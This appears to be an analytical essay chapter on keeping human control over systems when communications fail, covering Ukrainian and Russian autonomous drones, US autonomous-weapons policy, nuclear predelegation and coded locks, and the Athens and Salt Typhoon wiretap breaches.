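A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass cable behind it as it flies. Video and commands travel through the cable as light, so there is no radio signal to jam or trace. Russian forces began using these drones to serious effect in mid-2024, and ISW reported a year later that Ukraine was racing to catch up. According to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026), fibre-optic drones made up 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard used by September 2026, up from about a fifth.

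The National Guard's shift toward cables is strong evidence against the idea that jamming must lead to drones without pilots. Under heavy pressure to get around jamming, its units chose equipment that keeps a person watching until impact. They probably chose it because it worked, and human control continued as a side effect. The Guard is only one part of Ukraine's forces, though, and its missions may suit cables better than other units' missions do.

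A cable also has drawbacks. The drone must carry the reel, which leaves less capacity for anything else, and it can fly no farther than the cable is long. Suppliers have been making longer cables, and Safronov (2026), in *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long*, reports that a Chinese firm offers 100-kilometre reels on the Russian market. A drone that can carry that much cable won't necessarily get that far in combat, though. Defenders can also cut the cable. Amos Chapple of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty describes in *«Розумний колючий дріт»* ("Smart barbed wire") a fence-like device that Ukraine uses to snag and cut the cables of passing drones. Such a fence protects only the ground where soldiers have put it up, while a jammer can cover a wide area, so the cable still seems a clear improvement on radio.

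Russia has tried to harden the radio link against jamming for drones that fly hundreds of kilometres to reach a city. *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026) describes long-range Russian drones with cameras that form mesh networks, in which each drone can relay signals for the others. If one connection fails, the signal may get through by another route. This effort suggests that Russian commanders have a use for live human guidance. A person watching through the camera can find a more valuable target or correct an error, which is useful even to an attacker with no concern for civilians.

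### The gas station in Zaporizhzhia

On July 6, 2026, Russian drones attacked a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. The New York Times later reported that an experimental AI system had guided the drone responsible. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the evidence, which came from Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none of the roughly six drones in the group was transmitting. The investigators also said they could tell from the software which kinds of objects it had been trained to recognise and attack.

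They believe a person chose the gas station and the drone was supposed to choose a target there, such as a propane tank. This puts the case between homing and unrestricted target choice. Nobody could look at the people there before the strike. According to CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026), the drone hit a wall and exploded before it reached its target. The deaths may therefore have resulted more from poor flying than from a bad choice by the software, but a pilot might have prevented either.

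The missing antennas are good evidence that nobody was steering by radio. The account of how the software chose targets relies more on Ukrainian investigators. They showed Times reporters the remains of two similar drones, but the wreckage of the one that killed the three people did not appear in the article. *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* (Dubow, 2026) called the attack possibly the first time Russia had used a drone that could pick a target and detonate using only onboard AI. The "possibly" is warranted because of the drones ISW had described a year earlier.

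Ukraine is moving in the same direction. Its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that its forces were testing drones in occupied Crimea that select targets independently. Meduza knew of no reported deaths from those tests as of August 2026.

### Kyiv on December 2

Jet-powered Russian drones attacked Kyiv in daylight on December 2, 2026, damaging the National Opera House and the German embassy. NV's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026) reported nine deaths and 29 drones, while The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine war latest* (2026) reported ten deaths and 35 drones.

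Serhii Beskrestnov, who advises Ukraine's president on defence technology, wrote that day that two electronic "domes" protected Kyiv, one blocking satellite guidance and the other blocking radio control. As a result, he said, Russia was now using the drones' own guidance and shelling the city practically "at random" (UNITED24 Media, *Why Ukraine's Electronic Warfare Defenses Can't Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*).

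Reporters understood him in different ways. According to NV, he explained that a Shahed that loses remote guidance normally searches for a target until it runs out of fuel, and that Russia used a different procedure on December 2. In its introduction, NV describes the drones as selecting targets with onboard systems. Stanovych (2026), in *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen*, took him to mean that a jammed drone hits whatever is there when it loses its way. If this reading is right, the drone did not choose a target, and the attack should be classed as a navigation failure, however autonomous the guidance was before that.

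Beskrestnov works for one side of the war and has reasons to describe the attack as he did. If the strikes were random, the jamming worked. He also pointed out that Ukraine makes its own jammers but has to import the missiles that can shoot these drones down, so his account is an argument for more missiles.

Other evidence supports parts of it. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, cites research by the Ukrainian news site AIN and the investigation firm Molfar, which found that the drones used autonomous guidance and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. But that some designs can do this doesn't establish what these drones did. *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей* (Skuratov, 2026), a summary of a Financial Times report, refers to analysts and officials in general, but Beskrestnov is the only person it names on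 what a jammed drone does next.

Russian sources also describe the technology as real. *«Такие технологии Россия применяет давно»* (Skubei, 2026), an article for the state broadcaster RT, quotes experts who say that Russia has long used AI in drones. They were responding to a statement by Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian official, that Russia had overtaken Ukraine in this field, and a state broadcaster has a strong incentive to agree with praise of Russian weapons.

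The claim of randomness is weaker. Skuratov also reports that the military analyst Rob Lee saw more frequent strikes on central Kyiv as a sign that Russia had changed its tactics and become more willing to take risks. Kyrylo Budanov, who heads the Ukrainian president's office, accused Russia of openly targeting embassies. An attack could be both deliberate and random if Russian planners choose the district and the drone's software, or chance, determines which building it hits. On this evidence, the drones very likely reached Kyiv without live human guidance, but it is much less certain that their software picked out the buildings they struck.

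Russia's engineers could have made a drone break off its attack once it lost reliable guidance, so jamming didn't force Russia to accept this outcome. In the break-even condition, Russia's s is close to zero because it bears almost none of the harm to people in Kyiv. It may even count that harm as a benefit. The Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin, whom Kryzhanivska quotes, argues that Russia is using Ukrainian cities as a testing ground, where even a badly aimed strike provides data for improving the guidance. An operator with those incentives values a pilot only for military accuracy. Once jamming removes that advantage, the operator has no reason of its own to hold back the strike.

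Jamming can protect the building that Russia meant to hit while moving the danger to people nearby. Ukraine would probably still be worse off without it, since accurate drones could then hit power stations or command posts, but jamming helps less than it would against drones that abort their attack when they lose guidance.

### What US policy requires

The United States has had a written policy on autonomous weapons since 2012, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Bondar notes that Ukraine has no formal definition of the term and that Ukrainians often use it for any uncrewed vehicle with basic functions such as navigation.

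The directive requires that designs allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", without fixing what level is appropriate. It doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every strike. Developers must test weapons under realistic conditions, including against enemy countermeasures. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them. Exceptions include human-supervised systems that defend bases against incoming missiles.

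Under another provision, if people are supposed to select an uncrewed weapon's targets, the weapon must not start selecting its own when it loses communications. A homing drone could still continue toward the truck its pilot had marked. But a drone that responded to jamming by looking for a new target, as Beskrestnov said the usual Shahed does, would count as an autonomous weapon and would need the senior review.

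The directive is now under revision, and its existing requirements apply until a new version replaces them. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, NSPM-11, ordered the department to issue an update within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes this as the first fixed schedule for revising the policy. It also argues that the definition should cover the whole chain of software that leads to a strike, not just the weapon. That would matter where one program proposes targets and a separate drone attacks them, since neither may look fully autonomous on its own.

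Because the directive is department policy, the department can weaken it without a vote in Congress. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants Congress to write a minimum level of human involvement in lethal decisions into law. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) accepts that autonomy is valuable where communications fail. Such failures are likely to be common. Analysts at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, advise US forces to assume that jamming and cyberattacks will disrupt their connections in the next major war. If the law simply required live approval, commanders who lost their connection to a weapon would have to either break the law or not use the weapon. The law would need to specify what a weapon may do when nobody can reach it, a question governments have also faced over the delegation of nuclear authority.

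### Losing permissions fast and regaining them slowly

Oktenli, writing in 2026 for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US Army's academy, proposed a scheme for that situation. A weapon would lose permissions at once when the evidence behind them degrades, and regain them slowly. The weapon would enforce these rules locally, so jamming could not switch them off.

Designers would first define an "evidence envelope" for each type of action, a list of what must currently be true before the weapon may navigate, transmit, propose a target, track it, recommend an attack or carry one out. The conditions could include working sensors, a confirmed target identity, a trustworthy position, recent data, agreement between sensors, distance from protected sites and the operator's status. Legal and military reviewers would see these conditions before the weapon entered service, so they would not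 have to reconstruct them after an accident.

Oktenli then separates the rule for losing a permission from the rule for getting it back. An invented example shows why the two should differ. Suppose that a drone's navigation has just failed a check, and that there is an 80% chance an enemy is interfering with it. A healthy system passes the check 95% of the time, and a system under interference passes it 50% of the time. The odds of interference start at 4 to 1, and after n passes in a row they are

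4 × (0.50 / 0.95)ⁿ

After one good reading, the chance of interference is still 68%. Bringing it below 5% takes seven good readings in a row. A drone that regained its permission to strike after the first good reading would usually do so while the enemy was still interfering. Losing the permission quickly does much less harm, since a false alarm leads at most to a missed attack.

The calculation assumes that each check is independent of the last. An enemy who has found a way to fool the check may fool it all seven times, and then waiting longer would not help. Agreement between different sensors helps because the enemy has to deceive all of them in consistent ways.

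The scheme has an obvious military weakness. If jamming makes weapons hold their fire, an enemy can protect its artillery or headquarters by putting a jammer next to them. Slow recovery makes this worse. If a drone needs ten minutes of good evidence before it may strike again, a short burst of jamming every nine minutes would keep it from striking.

Oktenli wants the requirement to specify a process, with different results for different weapons, instead of a single recovery time. A short-range defence system facing a mass attack would need a different recovery rule from a loitering munition (a drone that circles while it waits for a target) operating near civilians. The defence system could recover quickly, because the people it protects might die during a delay. Separate permissions also help, because a jammed drone might lose only its permission to strike and continue to navigate and track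 its target until the evidence improved.

This would make the sanctuaries smaller and shorter-lived, but it can't eliminate them. A weapon that holds its fire when jammed near civilians will sometimes spare a legitimate military target, and an army that wants to protect those civilians has to accept that loss. People in central Kyiv would have been safer on December 2 if Russian drones had followed such a rule. Russia had no incentive to adopt it, and an army that adopted it alone would give up some attacks that its enemy could still carry out. The SEC solved this problem for brokers by imposing the same checks on all of them, but no regulator has such authority over two armies at war.

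## Nuclear weapons and the threat to the line of command

Losing contact with nuclear forces is more dangerous than losing contact with a drone, because the government may then be unable to retaliate at all. An enemy who expects that has a reason to strike first. In the 1950s, the United States responded to this risk by giving some commanders permission in advance to use nuclear weapons. From the early 1960s, it also put coded locks on many of the weapons so that nobody could use them without a code from higher command.

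US policymakers wanted nuclear weapons that would always work if called upon and never explode by accident or mistake (Stark, 2015, *Sandia Labs documentary gives detailed history of nuclear weapons*). Engineers call this "always/never". The two requirements conflict because each extra condition a weapon must meet before it detonates is also something that can fail in wartime.

The US military still measures the "always" half. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, it tests "the probability that crews will receive a valid Emergency Action Message" and carry out the launch. The "never" half is harder to measure. Designers aim for a chance of less than one in a billion that a faulty component sets off a nuclear explosion in normal conditions, and they have to calculate a probability that small because they can't measure it directly.

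### Permission in advance

Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a scholar of nuclear command, thought that each side could easily have killed the other's leaders or cut them off from their forces. Blair (2014) drew on declassified US studies collected by the journalist Eric Schlosser, which all concluded that a small number of Soviet weapons could kill the American leadership and destroy its means of sending launch orders.

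Officials worried that delays could occur even without an attack. In March 1956 the Department of Defense (1956) told President Eisenhower that a practice alert had exposed possible serious delays in getting weapons from the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that then held many of them. These delays would be in moving the weapons, not in getting permission to fire them.

Eisenhower first gave advance permission to use nuclear weapons, for air defence, on April 18, 1956. On May 22, 1957, he approved a broader permission that also covered attacks from the sea, attacks on US forces abroad and retaliation for a nuclear attack on the United States. (Both dates come from *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, a 1958 analysis by the National Security Council's executive secretary.) A week before the broader approval, Smith and Bowie (1957), in *Use of Nuclear Weapons*, had advised the Secretary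 of State to accept its most important provision, which let the head of Strategic Air Command (SAC) use nuclear weapons if a nuclear attack made it impossible to reach the president. SAC ran the long-range bombers and later the missiles.

The 1957 permission could not take effect until officials had written detailed instructions, and Eisenhower kept objecting to loose wording. At a meeting in December 1958, he asked whether the commander would decide that he had to destroy targets on land if an enemy submarine fired two torpedoes at an aircraft carrier. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*, Eisenhower also brought up the USS Panay, an American gunboat that Japanese aircraft sank in China in 1937. He did not want a commander to treat an incident like that as a major attack.

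Lay had found similar gaps. One draft listed a single submarine trying to slip into a major US port as an example of an attack. It also let commanders assume that an unidentified submarine or aircraft taking part in an attack was Soviet or Chinese. Lay asked whether it might instead come from a Middle Eastern country.

Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, published most of the resulting text. It carries dates from January 1959 to May 1960, and the National Security Archive, the research group that obtained it, puts Eisenhower's approval in late 1959. The Archive also published a 1964 summary by McGeorge Bundy, President Johnson's national security adviser, which set out what senior commanders could do:

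| Situation | Advance permission |
|---|---|
| Bombers or submarines threaten US territory | Use nuclear weapons against them in the upper atmosphere or at sea without consulting the president |
| Soviet forces attack US forces overseas | Try to reach the president, then use nuclear weapons against the attackers, but not against Soviet territory unless the United States is also under attack |
| Soviet strategic forces attack the United States and nobody can reach the president | SAC's commander orders an attack on the Soviet Union |

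The permission for overseas forces applied even if the enemy had not used nuclear weapons first. As Burr points out, if a conventional invasion had overwhelmed US troops in West Germany, the American commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war himself. His authority would have lasted only until he could reach the president.

Unlike the weapons in Oktenli's scheme, which would lose permissions, Eisenhower's commanders gained authority when they lost contact. He had good reason for this, because if losing contact had disarmed the bombers, the Soviet Union could have protected itself by cutting their communications. But a broken cable or a confused headquarters might also have cut contact, so the instructions to SAC added a safeguard. According to the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, they applied once officers had confirmed through set procedures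 that a nuclear attack had "in fact occurred" and could not reach the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. That made an accidental launch much less likely, although officers might have had to confirm the attack over the same damaged network.

President Kennedy left the instructions in place, and Johnson approved nearly identical ones in March 1964. During that year's election campaign, Johnson denied that commanders had any such authority, and he never corrected the record. Historians learned of the instructions only in the early 1980s. The instructions could make retaliation more likely, but because they were secret, they could not discourage a Soviet attack on the leadership unless Soviet planners guessed that they existed. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles had feared that allies who found out about them would restrict American weapons on their soil or even try to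 expel US forces.

### A lock that needs a number

In late 1960, members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured NATO bases where allied aircraft stood ready with American bombs. In some places the only sign of American control was a young sentry with a rifle. The committee's chairman, Chet Holifield, later called this "just a token custody". Harold Agnew, a physicist advising the group, suggested an electronic lock that only Americans could open. President Kennedy stopped sending weapons to the allies until plans for such locks were under way, according to the National Security Archive. In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160*, dated June 6, 1962, he ordered locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those in American units.

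A permissive action link, or PAL, is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right code. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, described the equipment available in 1962. Bombs and longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that opened with a preset number. On some other weapons, a combination lock would cover the socket for an arming plug that the weapon needed in order to fire.

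Wiesner thought these locks would probably stop a mentally disturbed individual and would certainly deter troops from using weapons without orders in a crisis or battle. He did not think they could fully protect a weapon held by an organised group or a foreign power. With enough time, captors could bypass the lock, unless the weapon destroyed itself when they tried.

A thief could also guess the code. A four-digit lock has 10,000 combinations, so trying them all at one every five seconds would take about 14 hours. Later locks used six or more digits and disabled the weapon after too many wrong attempts. If a six-digit lock allowed ten attempts (a hypothetical limit), a thief's chance of guessing the code would be one in 100,000. These locks, called permissive action links (PALs), cannot stop a president from giving a reckless order.

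Locks against unauthorised use and protections against accidents both work by keeping a circuit open, but they also differ in when that circuit should close. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001), a history by a career weapon-safety engineer, describes this conflict. The circuit that prevents accidents should close as late as possible, after the crew has committed to a target, while the coded lock's circuit should close soon after the order arrives so that the weapon is ready in time.

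In flight, the old F-4 fighter could not send the signal that released one of the two accident protections on a new type of bomb. Stevens wanted the ground crew to send the signal as late as they could. The Air Force instead used a bypass switch, so aircraft on alert in peacetime carried bombs with one of the two protections already off.

### What the generals feared

General Lyman Lemnitzer, who chaired the Joint Chiefs, accepted that locks were useful where foreigners might seize a weapon, but he was much less willing to put them on weapons in American hands. In September 1962 he told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962) that in a nuclear war "communications are going to be tenuous". A strike on one headquarters might leave American troops with weapons that did not work. His concern was reasonable, since the committee had found a base that relied on commercial and local telephone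 lines to reach the NATO commander in Paris.

Wiesner had already answered part of this objection. A PAL needs a link only when someone sends the code, whereas a drone pilot needs one for the whole flight. Since commanders weren't supposed to fire without an order, headquarters could send the code with the order. If a war seemed close, headquarters could also release the codes early to the American officers guarding the weapons, who would then be as ready as they had been before the locks.

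This answer works for a commander who is waiting for an order, but not for one who has advance permission to act without it. An American general in Europe with Eisenhower's permission could not have acted on it without the code, so the choice of who held the codes also determined who could use that permission.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each headquarters has a 30% chance of surviving a surprise attack and getting the code out. If only one headquarters holds the code, the weapons stay locked 70% of the time. If ten hold it and their chances are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

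1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%

But ten groups of people could now misuse the code. If each group has a one in 10,000 chance of doing so each year, the total risk rises to about one in 1,000 a year. Better communications, unlike a better lock, would remove this trade-off, because fewer headquarters would then need the code.

### The Minuteman code dispute

Kennedy's order covered weapons in Europe, not the Minuteman missiles that SAC kept in silos in the United States. In August 1963 officials were still waiting to read a feasibility study before deciding about those missiles, according to the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963). Robert McNamara, then defence secretary, later recalled personally ensuring that the missiles got locks.

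Blair (2004), in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, wrote that the locks had been installed but that Strategic Air Command had set them all to zeros, because it worried more about delays to a wartime launch than about an unauthorised one. Blair, who had served in a Minuteman crew in the early 1970s, recalled a checklist that told crews to make sure nobody had accidentally dialled in any digit except zero. By his account, the locks took effect only in 1977. McNamara was "shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged" when Blair told him about the zeros.

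When the House Armed Services Committee asked the military about the story, the military replied that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

Blair (2015) responded with quotations from the missile's technical manuals. In the 1973 version, the code switches were set to 00000000 "under normal conditions", and the launch checklist had no step for entering anything else. Blair said that the March 1978 version was the first since 1962 to mention unlock codes. He also quoted SAC's history of 1977, which describes removing the enabling code from the launch control centres and fitting panels that required a code from the launch order.

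That history is the best evidence in the dispute, because SAC wrote it soon after the change and was not arguing the point in public. If Blair quoted it accurately, crews before 1977 could enable their missiles without a code from outside the crew. Two crew members still had to turn their keys to launch, but the lock added little protection against a crew that had decided to act together.

It is less certain that eight zeros were the code. The military's denial could be literally true if the zeros were only a resting position and the equipment supplied another number when the crew turned the enabling switch. Blair insisted that the missiles would not accept a launch command without the zeros. The manuals also give no reason for the setting, so his claim that SAC chose it to get around a safeguard rests mainly on his own account.

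SAC's reason for the 1977 change was mostly to save money. It wanted fewer crews, which meant more frequent shifts, so it decided to let one of the two crew members sleep on duty. That weakened the rule that two people must always watch each other, and a working lock made up for it. (Blair said that crews had been sleeping anyway.)

### Britain and the Soviet Union

Britain relied on its officers rather than coded locks for much longer. In November 2007 the BBC programme Newsnight reported that the Royal Air Force's nuclear bombs still had no coded locks when they were retired in 1998, and that crews armed them with a key like one for a bicycle lock. The government's scientific adviser, Solly Zuckerman, had recommended American-style locks in 1966. The Royal Navy objected to the suggestion that senior officers might disobey clear orders.

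The Navy's case is stronger for submarines than for bombs at an airfield. Radio reaches a submerged submarine poorly, and a lock that needed a code from shore could make the submarine useless after an attack on London. Each prime minister instead writes a letter to the submarine commanders with instructions in case the government no longer exists. For similar reasons, the US Navy kept PALs off its submarine missiles for decades and relied on procedures that involved much of the crew.

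Britain has had nuclear-armed submarines on continuous patrol since 1969 without an unauthorised launch, but that record is only limited evidence that the risk is acceptably low. Even if the risk were 5% a year, which nobody would accept, the chance of 57 years without an unauthorised launch would be about one in twenty. The case for relying on discipline therefore has to rest on how well the Navy selects its officers and how many of them must cooperate in a launch.

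In 1985, the Soviet Union put into service a system called Perimeter, which David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes. The leadership could switch it on in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions and contact with the military command was lost, authority passed to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could launch command rockets, which would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet designers had considered a fully automatic version, but Perimeter left the last decision to the officers.

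Like Eisenhower's instructions, Perimeter gave more authority to subordinates when they lost contact with their leaders. In a crisis, a leader who trusted that retaliation would follow even after his death would have less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. But the officers in the bunker would have had very little information, and false sensor readings during a real communications failure could have misled them. The Soviet Union also kept Perimeter secret, so it did little to deter the United States.

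### Why the locks lasted

American generals disliked the locks, and a Sandia engineer who helped install them remembered "extreme resentment" among some of the military, according to Stevens. Unlike stock traders, who can trade elsewhere, the generals had no other source of weapons, and a president had ordered the locks. Kennedy also made the locks a condition of sending more weapons to Europe, so commanders who wanted those weapons had a reason to accept the locks. Even so, the Minuteman dispute suggests that an order from the top may not be enough if nobody checks what operators have done with the lock.

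The locks were also cheap. The government asked Congress for $23.3 million to develop and produce them. They take no time in daily use because nobody fires the weapons. In the break-even condition, *d* is almost zero on an ordinary day and *H* is enormous.

No enemy has tested the locks, either, as enemies have tested drones' radio links by jamming them. Nobody has fought the kind of war that Lemnitzer feared, in which the locks would put their users at a disadvantage, and that may be partly why the locks have survived.

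Minuteman crews now need codes to enable and launch their missiles, according to Air Force Global Strike Command. Crews change the codes every year. This used to require opening each site for up to 20 hours with extra guards, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Crews can now send the new codes from the launch control centre, according to MilitarySpot's *ICBM launch codes changed remotely*. That saves most of the labour, but the Air Force has to protect the equipment that sends the codes.

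## Wiretap access in telephone networks

In Greece in 2004 and 2005, intruders used a telephone network's own wiretapping functions to tap about a hundred of its customers' phones, including the prime minister's. In 2024, US officials disclosed that Chinese hackers had broken into American carriers and copied some of the information that law enforcement had requested under court orders. US agencies then advised senior officials to use encrypted apps that carriers cannot tap.

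### How a lawful wiretap works

A lawful wiretap usually starts with a court order. An investigator takes the order to the suspect's telephone company, where an employee enters the number to tap. The company's switch, the computer that connects calls, then copies each of the suspect's calls to a line that the police monitor. The original call goes through as usual, so neither speaker notices.

In the United States, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) of 1994 requires carriers to build wiretap access into their networks. The FBI wanted such a law because digital telephony was making the old way of tapping a line obsolete, according to Nextgov's *It's time to rethink how wiretaps work after Chinese hack, experts say*. A carrier must be able to intercept one subscriber's communications and supply available records of that person's calls without alerting the subscriber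 or exposing other people's communications. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US carriers, extended the law to broadband providers and many internet telephone services.

CALEA also restricts who can start a tap. Under section 105, which the FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025) quotes, a tap inside a carrier's switching premises needs both a court order or other lawful authority and the "affirmative intervention" of one of the carrier's own employees. The employee requirement is meant to protect customers from an investigator acting alone.

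A wiretap is an oversight channel because investigators use it to watch what someone does. Unlike a trading program or a drone, the person being watched has a right to privacy and may have good reasons to avoid the channel. A journalist may need to protect a source, and a dissident may live under a government that misuses its warrants. The carrier is the operator, but its customers can avoid the wiretap by communicating another way.

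The tap doesn't delay the call, so its main drawbacks are its expense and the opening it gives intruders. A carrier suffers little of the harm from the crimes that wiretaps help to solve, so it might never build the port unless the law required it. It also suffers only part of the harm when an intruder listens to its customers, so it has too little reason to secure the port well. CALEA required carriers to build the port but set no minimum cybersecurity standards, as Crystal Morin, a former US Air Force intelligence analyst, told Nextgov.

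### The Athens affair

*The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis, 2007) reconstructs what happened at Vodafone Greece from parliamentary testimony and technical documents. The company used switches made by the Swedish company Ericsson, which sold two pieces of interception software. One ran inside the switch and copied calls. The other was an optional management program in which staff entered warrants, so that an auditor could compare the warrants with the taps actually running.

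An upgrade in early 2003 installed call-copying software on Vodafone's switches, which allowed them to tap calls. Vodafone had not bought the management program, so its staff lacked the normal tool for ordering a tap or spotting an unauthorised one.

In August 2004, just before the Athens Olympics, intruders installed their own software in three of Vodafone's exchanges, and in October they installed it in a fourth. They altered 29 of the roughly 1,760 blocks of code in the exchange software while the exchanges kept running. Ericsson had made such live changes possible so that upgrades would not cut off calls.

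The rogue software started taps directly and sent the copied calls to mobile phones that the intruders had registered. It stored the tapped numbers in a hidden part of the switch's memory, and the intruders could turn off logging of their commands. The targets included the prime minister and his wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens, peace activists and an employee of the US embassy.

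The intruders accidentally exposed themselves on January 24, 2005, when they updated their software and stopped some text messages from getting through. The switch automatically reported the failures, and Vodafone asked Ericsson to investigate. Ericsson's engineers searched the copies that the switch regularly makes of its memory and found the list of tapped numbers and a program equivalent to about 6,500 lines of code.

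Ericsson told Vodafone about the software on March 4. Four days later, Vodafone's chief executive ordered its removal, and the police lost a chance to locate the phones receiving the calls. Prevelakis and Spinellis think Vodafone's response almost certainly alerted the intruders, although in their own timeline those phones made no more calls after March 4, so the intruders may have known sooner. Vodafone also lost evidence. It kept the switches' command logs for only five days to leave space for billing data, and an upgrade in July wiped the access records on two servers. The Greek communications privacy authority fined the company €76 million in December 2006. In 2015, Greek authorities issued an arrest warrant for a former official at the US embassy in Athens.

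Buying the missing management program might not have helped, because the rogue software kept its list of numbers outside the registry that an auditor would have checked. A search of the call records might have worked better, because calls on the tapped phones coincided with calls to the intruders' phones.

Spinellis's blog post *A Phone Exchange Rootkit* (2007) reports that the computer scientists Matt Blaze and Steven Bellovin both took the affair as evidence that built-in interception invites abuse. Bellovin also stressed logging and procedure. Intruders this skilled could perhaps have written their own call-copying function, but Ericsson's software saved them the work and set up the same kind of connection as a lawful tap.

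### What Salt Typhoon took

Salt Typhoon is a hacking group that the US government links to China. In the autumn of 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that the group had broken into AT&T, Verizon and Lumen. The newspaper said the hackers may have spent months inside the systems these companies use for court-ordered wiretaps.

That November, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) confirmed part of this. Hackers had stolen customers' call records from several companies and compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. They had also copied "certain information that was subject to U.S. law enforcement requests" under court orders.

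Such information would probably tell a foreign spy service whom American investigators were watching, possibly including its own agents. But the agencies did not say that the hackers had reached the tapping equipment or started their own taps, as the intruders in Athens did. Commentators have sometimes gone beyond the evidence. In October 2024, the security technologist Bruce Schneier wrote in *China Possibly Hacking US "Lawful Access" Backdoor* that the hackers "might have accessed" the wiretap systems. By the following April, *Arguing Against CALEA* (Schneier, 2025) treated this as established, but the news report it quoted in support was from October.

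Later disclosures suggest that ordinary security failures caused much of the damage. According to the FCC, the hackers used publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses. Biden administration officials said that basic precautions, such as prompt software updates and stronger logins for administrators, would have made the campaign "far riskier, harder and costlier for the Chinese". The Record's *Lawmakers introduce bill for voluntary telecom cyber rules after Salt Typhoon hacks* (2026) reports that the hackers breached at least nine US carriers and focused on about 150 prominent people, including Donald Trump and JD Vance. In some cases they intercepted audio and text.

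The campaign also reached well beyond the United States. An advisory that CISA (2025) issued with other American and foreign agencies describes Chinese state-sponsored hackers keeping long-term access to networks on several continents, in activity that overlaps with Salt Typhoon. In August 2026, a House investigation found that three Chinese state-owned carriers still had equipment, data centre space or network connections in the United States despite federal restrictions. *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that one of their networks appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers. That is a reason to investigate the network, but traffic can cross a network without its owner's help.

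Well before the disclosures, a June 2022 report commissioned by CISA found "major structural vulnerabilities" in US telephone networks. CISA kept the report from the public for four years. Senator Ron Wyden says that publishing it in 2022 would have given Congress time to require better security and prevent the hacks. This seems optimistic. One weakness in the report was SS7, an old protocol that carriers use to exchange signals about calls. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) cites former officials who said the hackers used SS7 for some early reconnaissance but not to get into the US networks. A law broad enough to cover basic precautions might have helped, but Congress would have had to pass it, and carriers to comply, within about two years.

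### Officials leave the carrier's network

In December 2024, CISA's *Mobile Communications Best Practice Guidance* told senior officials and politicians to assume that someone might intercept anything they sent by phone. Its first recommendation was "Use only end-to-end encrypted communications", and it named Signal as an example.

With end-to-end encryption, the sender's phone scrambles each message so that only the recipient's phone can read it. The carrier can still copy the message for the police, but the copy is unreadable. CALEA does not require a carrier to decrypt messages when customers supply the encryption and the carrier has no key.

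Ordinary text messages aren't end-to-end encrypted, so CISA told iPhone users to turn off the setting that sends a plain text when Apple's encrypted service is unavailable. It also advised people to stop receiving login codes by text, since an intruder inside the carrier's network could read them. Encryption may not hide who contacts whom, so CISA suggested checking how much of this information an app records.

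This is selection against oversight, even though the agencies meant to keep out Chinese spies, not to weaken wiretaps. The same encryption keeps out an investigator with a court order. Investigators lose little when a senator switches to Signal, because few senators are suspects. But suspects can download the same free app, and people who want to message the senator may have to install it too. CISA's advice doesn't show how many people switched because of Salt Typhoon, and many already used encrypted apps because they were cheap and convenient.

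Spies have also adapted by targeting the messaging apps themselves, and CISA has updated its guidance to tell users to remove unfamiliar linked devices and avoid unknown QR codes, according to Expert Insights' *CISA Warns of Rising Global Campaigns Targeting Secure Messaging Apps*. An attacker who links another device to someone's account can read the messages without breaking the encryption. This usually requires deceiving people one at a time, while an intruder in a carrier's network can reach many customers at once.

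### Can lawful access be kept lawful?

Security researchers argue that nobody can reserve built-in access for lawful users. Software can check a password or a digital certificate, but it can't tell whether a police officer or a thief entered it. Blaze told Congress in 2025 that CALEA's requirements had barely changed in three decades, while the networks had become ordinary computer systems with a much larger attack surface. He called something like Salt Typhoon "inevitable". The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, cites Athens and Salt Typhoon as evidence that any back door for the police will also let in criminals and spies.

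An invented example shows how far this argument goes. Suppose that 100 carriers each have a 1% chance per year of losing control of their wiretap system, and that these chances are independent. The chance that at least one carrier loses control in a given year is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

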